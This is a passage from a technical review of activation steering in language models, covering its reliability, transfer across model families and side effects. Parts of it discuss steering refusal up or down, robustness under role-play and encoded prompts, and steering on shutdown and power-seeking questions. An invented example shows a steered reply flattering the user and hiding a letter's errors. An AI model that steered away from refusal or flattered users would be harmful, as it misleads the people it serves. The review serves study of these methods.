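| Target and method | Formality | Relevance | Fluency | Appropriate tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, CAA | 6.83 | 9.05 | 6.25 | 8.12 |
| Formal, Causal-Steer | 8.61 | 9.84 | 8.66 | 9.55 |
| Informal, CAA | 2.30 | 9.28 | 8.08 | 5.65 |
| Informal, Causal-Steer | 2.22 | 9.38 | 7.73 | 5.74 |

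Causal-Steer did much better than CAA at making answers formal, but the two were close for informal answers. Both methods' informal answers scored well on relevance and fluency but lower on appropriateness of tone. Increasing formality also made answers more conceptually difficult, and vice versa, so holding the text fixed didn't fully separate style from content.

The researchers also used the method to reduce toxicity in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On toxic prompts, the toxicity score fell from 0.181 to 0.061 and perplexity fell from 13.7 to 13.0. Activation addition lowered toxicity only to 0.162 and raised perplexity to 34.1. The toxicity test didn't include CAA, and none of these results measures politeness.

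### Persona Vectors

Persona Vectors is a 2025 method for automatically finding trait directions. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) applied it to 36 writing traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote opposing instructions for each trait and questions on varied subjects, and the model being steered wrote the replies. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers kept positive replies that scored above 50 and negative replies that scored below 50. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations over all reply tokens.

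Formal and informal tone were both among the ten most steerable traits in each model, though many traits weakened when the task changed to writing emails or summaries. Subbiah and colleagues didn't test politeness. Persona Vectors compared the judge with human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, so its comparison doesn't show how well the judge scores impoliteness.

### One example from pair to measurement

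Suppose a researcher writes 200 pairs like the better one above, on many subjects, and computes a politeness direction from them. A new test prompt contains a cover letter and the question "Is my cover letter ready to send?" A correct reply has to convey that the letter isn't ready, that the company name is wrong, and that three pages is too long.

One judge rates only the tone, from 0 to 10. In a separate run, another judge gets the list of facts and gives the reply 1 point for each fact it states, half a point for each it hints at and 0 for each it omits. Using separate runs makes a pleasant tone less likely to raise the content score. The replies and scores below are invented.

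| Strength | Reply | Tone | Facts | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "No. The company name is wrong, and three pages is too long." | 4 | 3 | Curt |
| 0.1 | "I'd hold off for now. The company name is wrong, and three pages is too long." | 6 | 3 | None |
| 0.2 | "You might perhaps want to check the company name, and it could be a little long." | 8 | 1 | Hedging |
| 0.3 | "What a wonderful letter! Thank you so much for sharing it." | 9 | 0 | Flattery |

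Choosing the steering strength by tone score alone would favour 0.3, and the user would send a letter addressed to the wrong company. Requiring the reply to include all three facts would favour 0.1. The judge should also record whether the first sentence answers the question, since a reply can include every fact and still put the answer after a string of compliments. The prompting baseline could use the instruction "Answer courteously, but state every problem plainly."

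## Whether the effect holds on new prompts

Steering with a politeness direction can raise the average politeness score while making many individual replies ruder. It can also work on prompts that resemble the contrast examples but fail when a developer adds a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how well steering works on average, on each input, and on prompts that take a different form.

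### What the average hides

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first systematic test of whether steering effects hold on new prompts. They applied CAA to two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion), and tested it on 40 sets of two-option questions about political and religious views, personality traits, and attitudes towards gaining power or being shut down.

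For each question they measured steerability, the slope of the logit difference against steering strength. The slopes varied widely within every set. For some behaviours, such as accepting a change to an equally harmless goal, they clustered around one positive value. For others, such as favouring short-term rewards, they formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. In several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, making them anti-steerable.

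Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep for the behaviours where steering worked worst and found the same best layer as for the others, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the poor results.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why steering is unreliable. They computed CAA directions for 36 behaviours in the same Llama model, using 250 pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other questions at strength 1. Steering raised the logit difference on average but lowered it on about a third of the inputs. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

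An input can be anti-steerable without the model's answer changing. If the logit difference falls from 5 to 4.8, the input counts as anti-steerable, but the model still almost certainly picks the same option. So probably well under a third of users would notice a worse answer. Even so, with this many anti-steerable inputs, someone who tests a direction on three or four prompts learns very little about how it will affect the next one.

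### Biases that balanced examples don't remove

Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters in their contrast examples, as well as "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. The model still responded more strongly to steering when the desired answer had a particular letter or word. Steering worked better with (B) as the desired answer for accepting a new neutral goal, and with (A) for one measure of self-awareness. Steering towards "Yes" was usually easier than steering towards "No".

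An average can hide this. Suppose steering raises the logit difference by 3 whenever the desired answer is "Yes" and lowers it by 1 whenever the desired answer is "No". With equal numbers of each, the average effect is a modest +1, even though half the inputs are anti-steerable and the direction mostly makes the model answer "Yes".

The letter and the word together explained much of the variation between inputs for some behaviours. For others, most of it remained unexplained, so there are probably other unidentified biases. Researchers can at least report results separately by any feature they suspect of causing bias. For politeness, they might compare prompts where the honest reply is good news with prompts where it is bad news.

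### Changing the instructions around the question

To test new prompt forms, Tan and colleagues added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You are politically liberal" or "You are not politically liberal". The sentence either replaced the system prompt or came at the start of the user's message. They then computed a direction in one setting and applied it in another.

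| Prompts used to compute the direction | Prompts used to test it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | User's message encourages the behaviour |
| Ordinary | User's message discourages it |
| System prompt encourages it | User's message discourages it |
| System prompt discourages it | User's message encourages it |

Behaviours that steered well on the original prompts usually steered well on the changed ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average on the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't capture this drop because it compares only the order of the behaviours. A few behaviours also scored far lower than their original scores would suggest.

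Some of that loss could come from the new prompts being harder to steer with any direction. To allow for this, Tan and colleagues calculated

relative steerability = slope with the old direction / slope with a direction computed from the new prompts

If the old direction has a slope of 0.6 on the new prompts and a direction computed from those prompts has a slope of 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The old direction is therefore three quarters as effective on those prompts as the new one.

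Directions transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings. The link was weak, with rank correlations of −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen between the gap in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability. If this link holds generally, a direction computed on ordinary prompts transfers less well to prompts that push the model away from the desired behaviour, which is where a developer most wants steering.

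These changes were also fairly small, since the questions kept their format and subject and only one sentence around them differed. Translating the prompts is a bigger change. In SteerScope's smaller model, difference in means kept less than half of its overall gain when the prompts were in other languages.

### Seven formats for the contrast prompts

One way to try to fix an unreliable direction is to write better contrast examples. Braun and colleagues varied whether the prompt ended with an answer letter, included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and included five example questions with answers. Using at least one of these three elements gives seven possible formats. They recorded the activation at the answer letter if there was one, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer.

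All seven formats worked on average, and none was clearly better. Between 29% and 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, depending on the format. The formats often gave very different directions for the same behaviour. Cosine similarities between pairs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost perpendicular. Several quite different directions also work for refusal.

Braun's thesis, which extends the paper, found that behaviours that steered well with one format generally steered well with the others. For many pairs of formats, this correlation was above 0.8. Correlations across individual inputs were much lower. The format with only the five examples even had negative correlations with several others, so it tended to work better on the inputs where they worked worse. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on the direction as well as the input.

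Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because of how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix this. That goes a little too far, because the seven prompt formats were all built from the same questions and none used free-form replies, so they cover only a small part of what a researcher could write. All the tests also used one format, which may have favoured directions computed from similar prompts.

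More examples make the direction more stable but not necessarily more reliable. With 5 to 30 pairs, Braun and colleagues got noticeably different directions from different random samples. With 200 to 500 pairs, the directions were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The thesis compared directions from 25 random samples of each size with one computed from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

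Directions from prompts with an instruction and no answer letter settled much faster, often passing 0.95 with only ten pairs, but they steered no better than the rest. The instruction is the same in every pair, so it produces nearly the same difference each time, including any effect of its wording.

### Two warning signs in the contrast examples

Steerable behaviours had high directional agreement, which a researcher can measure before steering. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference, v. In the small model from earlier, the differences within the two pairs were (2, 0, 1) and (4, −2, −1), so v = (3, −1, 0). Their cosine similarities with v are 0.85 and 0.97, so the directional agreement is 0.91, which is high.

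Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the least steerable group, many of the differences from individual pairs were nearly perpendicular to the direction. Directions for the more steerable behaviours also stabilised with fewer examples, because each new pair added little new information.

Disagreement also shortens v, because differences that point in opposite directions cancel. The thesis therefore divides the average length of the differences by the length of v. If every difference points the same way, the ratio is 1. In the small model it is 3.41 / 3.16 = 1.08. If the differences were (4, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0), v would be (1, 0, 0) and the ratio would be 3. In Braun's data, the ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

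High agreement can be misleading when there are few pairs, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Two perpendicular differences of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their mean, even though their similarity to each other is 0. With 250 mutually perpendicular differences of equal length, the similarity to the mean falls to 0.06. Agreement also depends on which examples are paired. Swapping the partners in the small model leaves v unchanged but changes the similarities to 0.84 and 0.92.

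The other warning sign is overlap between the two groups. To measure it, place every activation on the line through the two group averages and calculate

d′ = distance between the averages / √((variance of positives + variance of negatives) / 2)

On the politeness scale where the rude examples average 0 and the polite ones average 1, the two polite examples are at 0.7 and 1.3 and the two rude ones at −0.1 and 0.1. The variances are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05, so d′ is 1 / √0.05, or about 4.5, and the groups don't overlap. If both variances were 1, d′ would be only 1, and about 31% of the examples in each group would be closer to the other group's average than to their own, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Adding v moves every activation by the same amount, so the more the groups overlap, the more activations end up somewhere unhelpful. Across the 36 behaviours, a higher d′ also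 went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Braun then measured separation along two other directions, one found by a logistic regression probe and the other by linear discriminant analysis, which accounts for how the activations spread. Separation along these directions still predicted steerability, though the two groups separated almost completely even for behaviours that steered badly. This is only weak evidence that the model encodes those behaviours clearly along a direction other than the difference in means, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a classifier could find a clean boundary between almost any two groups of that size.

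Both warning signs rank behaviours but don't identify which inputs will fail. Neither has a cut-off, so it is easier to use them to compare two sets of contrast examples than to decide whether one set is good enough. The evidence consists of correlations from one model answering multiple-choice questions. Braun expects the result to hold for other transformers and other methods that add a constant vector, but has not shown this.

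### Whether the output layer can already read the concept

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a different check, based on the logit lens. The logit lens feeds the activation at one layer directly into the model's final step, skipping the layers in between. If the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and the most probable token is already "France", the concept is readable at that layer. Billa measures the share of prompts for which the most probable token is the correct one.

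Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and matched prompts, in five models. A concept's best score at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of the target token, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For example, steering worked well for which continent a place belongs to, which was readable, but didn't work for whether a number is odd or even, which was hardly readable.

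The logit lens also showed why steering at a middle layer can fail. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained network could recover the facts from middle layers, but the logit lens scored zero there and steering had no effect. Steering worked only in the later layers, where the logit lens score had risen.

This check is less useful for tone because it needs a single correct next token, and there isn't one for politeness. The correlation also fell to 0.18 when Billa compared concepts that differed in their prompt format and number of answers. Refusal steered well from the middle layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, where harmful and harmless requests were already well separated. Separation looks like the better check for behaviours like refusal.

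### Keeping one setting while the prompts change

A deployed system can't recalibrate the strength for every new prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore chose one strength for each method on separate calibration questions and kept it for every later test. They used multiple-choice questions to compare four methods, including CAA, on eight behaviours in six models. To pass, a method had to control the behaviour on ordinary prompts, preserve scores on general benchmarks, and keep working when the prompt changed.

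The changes included putting the question in a role description, putting it in a different template, and encoding its text. The table shows the average probability of the refusing answer. CAA was applied in every column except the first.

| Model | No steering | Ordinary prompt | Role description | Different template | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
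| Llama-2-13B chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Role descriptions and new templates had mixed effects on refusal. For hallucination, they did more harm in the smaller Llama, where a role description lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.67 and a new template lowered it to 0.72. Encoding the text brought every model's score close to 0.5 on both behaviours.

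Guessing between two options would score 0.5, so the models may have failed to understand the encoded questions. In that case, the score would be weak evidence about steering. The main results also leave out the unsteered scores on the changed prompts, which makes the other columns hard to interpret. If the role description alone raised refusal in Llama-2-7B from 0.65 to 0.78, the steered score of 0.80 would look like a success, even though steering added only 0.02, compared with the 0.12 it added on the original prompts.

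The pass mark has the same problem. Ding and colleagues divide the steered score on changed prompts by the steered score on ordinary ones, and judge each method by its worst result. For refusal, they reported this test for CAA and one other method in four models, and only CAA in Gemma-7B passed. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original. In Llama-2-7B the score fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which is 66%. Both ended near chance, and Gemma passed because it started lower. A better test would measure the gain over an unsteered model on the same changed prompts.

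The results on ordinary prompts don't have this flaw, but they are still discouraging. None of those eight combinations of method and model passed the control test for refusal, which required a high score, a clear improvement and consistent results. CAA did preserve general abilities in all four models. Ding and colleagues also found cases where steering moved the activations in a consistent direction on changed prompts but the behaviour still failed, so checking the activations isn't enough without also checking the answers.

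### Which behaviours respond in free text

Most of this evidence is based on which answer letter the model chooses. By contrast, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score its written replies from 0 to 100. They compared difference-in-means directions, all applied at layer 15, with a prompt that told the same model who or what to be.

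| Kind of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Writing as Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, which a constant vector doesn't add to the reply. This is plausible, and if it's right, steering is more likely to work for politeness, which is closer to agreeableness than to impersonating Curie.

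Their other results fit this division less well. When they varied the steering strength, character types reached some of the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of the order in the table. The best layer may also differ between kinds of behaviour, but they tried only one.

Steering also damaged the replies far more than prompting did. Average relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting. If these averages include the strongest settings, which went up to 20, they overstate the damage from a well-chosen strength. The low scores also cast doubt on the most striking result, that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting, because a judge could easily mistake an irrelevant reply for an invented one.

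Bas and Novak tested whether the size of the difference between positive and negative examples predicts steering success, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) across the 50 behaviours. This doesn't contradict Braun's result, because a large difference can still be inconsistent from pair to pair, and d′ divides the distance between the groups by their spread. The two studies also defined success differently. Bas and Novak used the final trait score, which would be high for any trait the model already showed without steering. They also describe the difference between examples as a difference in activations in one place and in trait scores in another, so it is unclear which they measured.

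The advice to collect more examples is better supported. For a vegan persona, directions from small sets worked best at low strengths, while directions from larger sets kept improving as the strength increased. Averaging over more pairs reduces noise in the direction, which matters more at high strengths because steering amplifies the remaining noise too.

### One vector that steers four tasks

A direction doesn't have to stand for one behaviour, and its strength doesn't have to control how much of that behaviour appears, although all these tests assume both. Hewitt showed this in work published in November 2026, using vectors trained by gradient descent. With the four-task vector, each strength steered the model towards only its own task, such as writing with negative sentiment, so raising the strength replaced one behaviour with another instead of intensifying the first.

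That contradicts one of the two properties that Olah put at the core of the linear representation hypothesis, that the length of a concept's vector represents its intensity. The other property is that concepts combine by adding their vectors, and the case where the sum of two vectors steered towards an unrelated third task contradicts it.

One objection is that nobody would find such vectors by accident. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers until the model does almost anything, while taking a difference in means offers no comparable way to build in three extra tasks. Hewitt doesn't accept that averages are more natural, and invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes the counterexamples. That is a fair challenge to the theory. But people using CAA need to know how often ordinary directions behave this way, and tests of vectors trained to do so can't measure that.

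Simply adding a direction to the activations works often enough to take seriously. All seven of Braun's formats moved the logit difference the intended way on average across inputs, and most behaviours that steered well in Tan's tests also steered well under new instructions. Hewitt accepts that additive steering works well and that some directions may really be linear. The objection is to relying on additive steering without testing it.

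Tan and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two kinds of evidence. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance, so success at small strengths on familiar prompts is evidence only that the model is linear nearby. The hypothesis makes the stronger claim that one direction works everywhere. Their own tests used strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and the anti-steerable inputs show that the claim often fails even within that range. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation, in which sensitive and insensitive regions surround a concept's central axis, so the same vector can succeed on one input and fail on another.

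Ordinary directions can also have a different kind of effect as the strength rises. In Mistral, for example, increasing the strength of the formality direction turned a reply into a reprimand. A developer who has tested a politeness direction at 0.1 and 0.2 can reasonably expect an intermediate effect at 0.15, but would need to test it again at 0.4.

A successful test still doesn't establish what the direction represents. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla split steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse-autoencoder features and checked whether the matching feature was among the top 20. In Gemma-2-2B, it was there at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, for all four steering methods and all five layers. The autoencoder may have caused some of these failures, since its features don't always match their labels. But the result is still a good reason to describe a politeness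 direction by which replies it produces on which prompts, rather than as the model's concept of politeness.

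## Whether the recipe works on other models

A developer who has a politeness direction for a Llama model and wants to steer a Qwen model can either repeat the recipe, by running the contrast pairs through the Qwen model and computing a new direction, or apply the Llama vector to the Qwen model. Repeating the recipe requires only that the Qwen model also have a usable direction for politeness. Reusing the vector also requires that the two models' activation spaces correspond closely enough for it to still represent politeness.

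Most published tests repeat the recipe on each model. Arditi and colleagues did this for refusal in 13 chat models, and Raj computed a new direction for every behaviour in each of four models.

### Refusal steering at three sizes

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, repeated CAA on the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each of their test questions gave a harmful request and two possible answers, one refusing and one complying. They added or subtracted the direction at each layer separately and measured how much the model's choice of the refusing answer changed. The effect peaked about 40% of the way through the layers.

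The peak effect was smaller in the larger models. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller ones. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three points that fall like this, so the good fit is no evidence that it would predict a fourth size.

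Ali and colleagues suggest that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. The larger models may instead have needed a different strength, since activation lengths vary between models. SteerScope found no such decline, and difference in means produced a bigger gain in the larger model.

Steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it at all three sizes. Ali and colleagues think this is because safety training had already pushed the models close to maximum refusal. That is plausible, but their short workshop paper covers only one behaviour and only multiple-choice answers.

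### Repeating a method in other families

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. None of the methods is CAA, but the study is the broadest check of whether steering results hold beyond the models in which they were first found.

The first method, DoLa, favours next tokens whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually. It adds no vector. The original study tested only Llama 1 models. Da Silva and colleagues tried ten models on TruthfulQA questions with one correct option, using the best settings for each. Accuracy rose in two (Llama 1 7B and Pythia 6.9B), stayed the same in five and fell in three.

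The other two methods are meant to replace worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples of a task, such as giving antonyms. A task vector is a whole activation from such a prompt, and it replaces the model's own activation at one layer. The table shows how often each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the same model reached with five examples in its prompt.

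| Method | At least 50% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% | 16% |

These shares count model-task combinations rather than models, so one model could succeed at translation and fail at antonyms. The best layer also varied widely. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, vocabulary size, attention type and other design features, and found no pattern that explained which models responded.

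The effects of steering with tone and refusal directions also vary between model families. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), steering strength correlated with output sentiment at 0.37 to 0.45 in three Llama and Mistral models, but had no measurable effect in the Qwen and Gemma families. Probes could still detect sentiment along the same direction in all four families. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions raised refusals strongly in Llama, moderately in Qwen and only a little in Gemma.

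Steering does work on Gemma in some cases. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether steering could make models acknowledge in their written reasoning that a hint in the prompt had influenced them. It worked in Gemma-3 12B but had no effect in Qwen-3.5 9B. The broadest of these 2026 tests, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models with directions for moral values and checked six related questionnaire scores. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

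### Reasoning models and mixtures of experts

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Some are also mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Either feature might change how a model responds to a constant steering vector.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tried to induce refusals with a direction taken from models trained to resist attacks. The direction had only a partial effect in Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B and the mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-20B, and no strength the researchers tried switched the behaviour cleanly. They had to tune the strength for each model because the direction's length differed between models. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning partly counteracts refusal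 steering, though they tested only one reasoning model, with 8 billion parameters.

Both studies are about refusal. A politeness direction might be easier to apply, since reasoning about whether a request is harmful has little to do with tone. It could also change the reasoning but not the answer, so researchers should score each separately.

### Why a finished vector doesn't fit

A steering vector can't be added to a model whose activations are a different size. Each activation has 3,584 numbers in Gemma-2-9B, for example, but 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. Matching sizes aren't enough for a vector to transfer, either. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, but they were trained separately, so the 17th number in one has no particular relation to the 17th number in the other. A program would add the copied vector without an error message, but the vector would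 push the activations in a close to random direction.

Researchers can get around this by running the same ordinary texts through both models and fitting a map between the activations:

h_new ≈ M h_old + b

A steering direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset b cancels and the new direction is Mv. Suppose each activation in the small model's counterpart has only two numbers, and the map turns (h₁, h₂, h₃) into (2h₂ + 5, h₁ + h₃). The polite average (4, 1, 1) becomes (7, 5) and the rude average (1, 2, 1) becomes (9, 2). Their difference is (−2, 3), which equals Mv for v = (3, −1, 0). The texts used to fit the map don't need politeness labels.

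### Models with a common ancestor

A steering vector can work unchanged on another version of the same model, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of the activation space intact. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), a vector trained on the Llama 2 7B chat model also steered Vicuna, another group's fine-tune of Llama 2. It also worked on a Chinese fine-tune, even with Chinese prompts.

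However, vectors can have a considerably weaker effect when moved to another model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve performance in mathematics and moved them from instruction-tuned or mathematical versions of a model to its base version. The moved vectors produced between 28% and 74% of the gain that the base model got from its own vectors.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* made a similar comparison between two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that reasons first (Think). It measured how much a trait direction improved predictions of text written with that trait. The improvement was 61.3% when the text and direction both came from Instruct, and 57.3% when one of them came from Think. Predicting text is an easier test than producing it, but the small gap suggests that training a model to reason doesn't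 necessarily change its trait directions much.

### Maps between sizes

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) mapped CAA directions from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. On multiple-choice questions, the larger model's answers when steered with the mapped direction correlated closely with its answers when steered with its own. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the same model answered the same questions both times, and its answers would have correlated even if neither direction had any effect.

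Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, included an unsteered comparison for the same pair of models. They moved directions that make a model reply in another language from one model to the other. The moved directions worked on average, but some languages transferred almost fully and others hardly at all. More common languages tended to transfer better, and directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) built its map from the models' stored vocabulary vectors instead of activations, and used it to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with steering vectors from the 1B and 3B models.

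*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest jump in model size. It studies models that can call external tools, for example to filter job applications, and that sometimes make a harmful call even while refusing in words. The researchers computed a direction for this behaviour in a small model and fitted a map on harmless tool requests to transfer it to a larger one. They then used it to steer the larger model away from unsafe calls. The rate of unsafe calls fell by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and by 35.15 points in Llama-3.1-70B. Random directions of the same strength changed the rate by at most 1.63 points, and accuracy on legitimate tool use hardly changed.

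The Llama figure depends heavily on the judge: the reduction ranges from 12.38 to 38.62 points with other judges. Even the lowest estimate shows that a 70-billion-parameter model can respond to a single direction, so the weak effect in the largest Llama 2 model doesn't mean that large models in general resist steering.

### Maps between families

Model families differ in their training data and usually in how they split text into tokens. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested every pairing of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using maps between models fitted on 12,800 neutral texts. They compared each mapped difference in means with the receiving model's own direction when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

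| What the researchers moved | Share of the receiving model's own result |
|---|---|
| Steering for truthfulness or sentiment | 44–93% |
| Steering towards "I don't know" on uncertain questions | 30–79% |
| Probes for truthfulness or sentiment | 81–91% |

Part of the loss may come from the maps, which predicted activations less accurately on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral ones. Steering strength didn't transfer between models either, even as a fraction of activation length. For their comparisons, Sadeghi and Becker added a vector one tenth as long as the activation in Llama and Qwen, but one hundredth as long in Gemma.

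Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a map for each pair of models. They run 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, through every model and describe a direction by its cosine similarity to each anchor's activation, after subtracting the anchors' average. They average these descriptions over several source models to get one number cᵢ per anchor. In a new model, the direction is

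v_new = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + c₃₀₀a₃₀₀

where each a is the new model's own centred activation for that anchor, scaled to length 1. The new model needs no examples of the behaviour.

A refusal direction built this way from four other families worked in Mistral 7B. Going from the strongest steering against refusal to the strongest steering towards it raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on one set of prompts and by 43 and 46 points on two others. The gain over the unsteered model is smaller, because part of each range comes from steering against refusal. Gemma was again the exception, as its directions had an average similarity of only 0.19 to those of the other families, compared with 0.79 among the other families themselves.

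For toxicity, Kim and Han tested only detection, which was nearly perfect on models other than Gemma. But their toxic examples were online comments and their non-toxic ones were news articles, so the direction could have detected the type of text rather than toxicity.

### When to move a vector, and who can

Transferring a politeness vector to another model is rarely worthwhile, because computing a new one takes minutes and the contrast pairs can be reused. Transfer makes more sense when examples of the behaviour are scarce. For instance, a well-trained model may produce too few unsafe tool calls to compute a direction from, while a smaller related model produces plenty. Even then, Bonás and colleagues found that transferred directions had no consistent advantage over those computed in the larger model.

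Both options require access to the model's activations, so outside users of a closed model can't use either. The provider could run all of these tests, but outsiders couldn't repeat them.

The contrast pairs, the method and the practice of starting near the middle layers carry over best from older or smaller models, but exact layers, steering strengths and effect sizes don't carry over. None of the transfer tests above measured politeness, and the largest model in them had 70 billion parameters, so predictions about politeness in much larger models are guesses.

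### Checks after a model update

Even a minor update can weaken a direction, so a team should repeat four checks before relying on it.

| Check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Layer | Sweep again, starting at the same fraction of the depth as before |
| Strength | Sweep again from zero, with a limit on damage |
| Effect | Compare steered and unsteered replies from the updated model on fresh prompts, and include a random direction |
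| Side effects | Repeat the tests of ability, factual content and needless refusal |

The layer needs checking on each new model because relative depth is only a rough guide. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* uses layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen 1.5 14B, while Bonás and colleagues used layers near the end of both their Llama models. PRISM has a rule worth copying for choosing the strength. It rejects any strength that lowers accuracy on legitimate tasks by more than five percentage points, then picks the smallest remaining one whose benefit is within one standard error of the best.

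The scoring method may also need replacing. Yang and colleagues compared automatic labels with human ones on 50 replies from their reasoning model. Matching stock phrases caught 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%. A team that kept the old phrase list after switching to such a model could wrongly conclude that refusal steering had stopped working.

Suppose the old model scored 4 out of 10 for politeness without steering and 7 with it. The updated model scores 6.5 without steering and 9 at the old strength, but at that strength it no longer points out that a cover letter names the wrong company. The direction still works, but the old strength is too high. If 6.5 is polite enough, the team can switch steering off.

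## Finding and limiting side effects

Tests of knowledge and fluency can miss other changes, so researchers have started to measure many behaviours at once, predict which ones a direction will change, and test ways to limit side effects.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring 67

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, persistence in debugging and strict refusal. For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means direction in three models, using about 50 pairs of prompts. They counted a direction as working only if it moved the score for its own behaviour the right way, which 52 directions did in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

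The researchers tested each direction on 96 prompts. A side effect can only appear if the prompt gives the model a chance to show it, so the prompts covered six situations, such as vague requests ("Book me a flight"), upset users and borderline harmful questions. The model wrote four replies to each prompt at each of five steering strengths, and a model judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. For each pair of steered behaviour and measured behaviour, the researchers averaged the slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength. This took about 128,000 replies per model.

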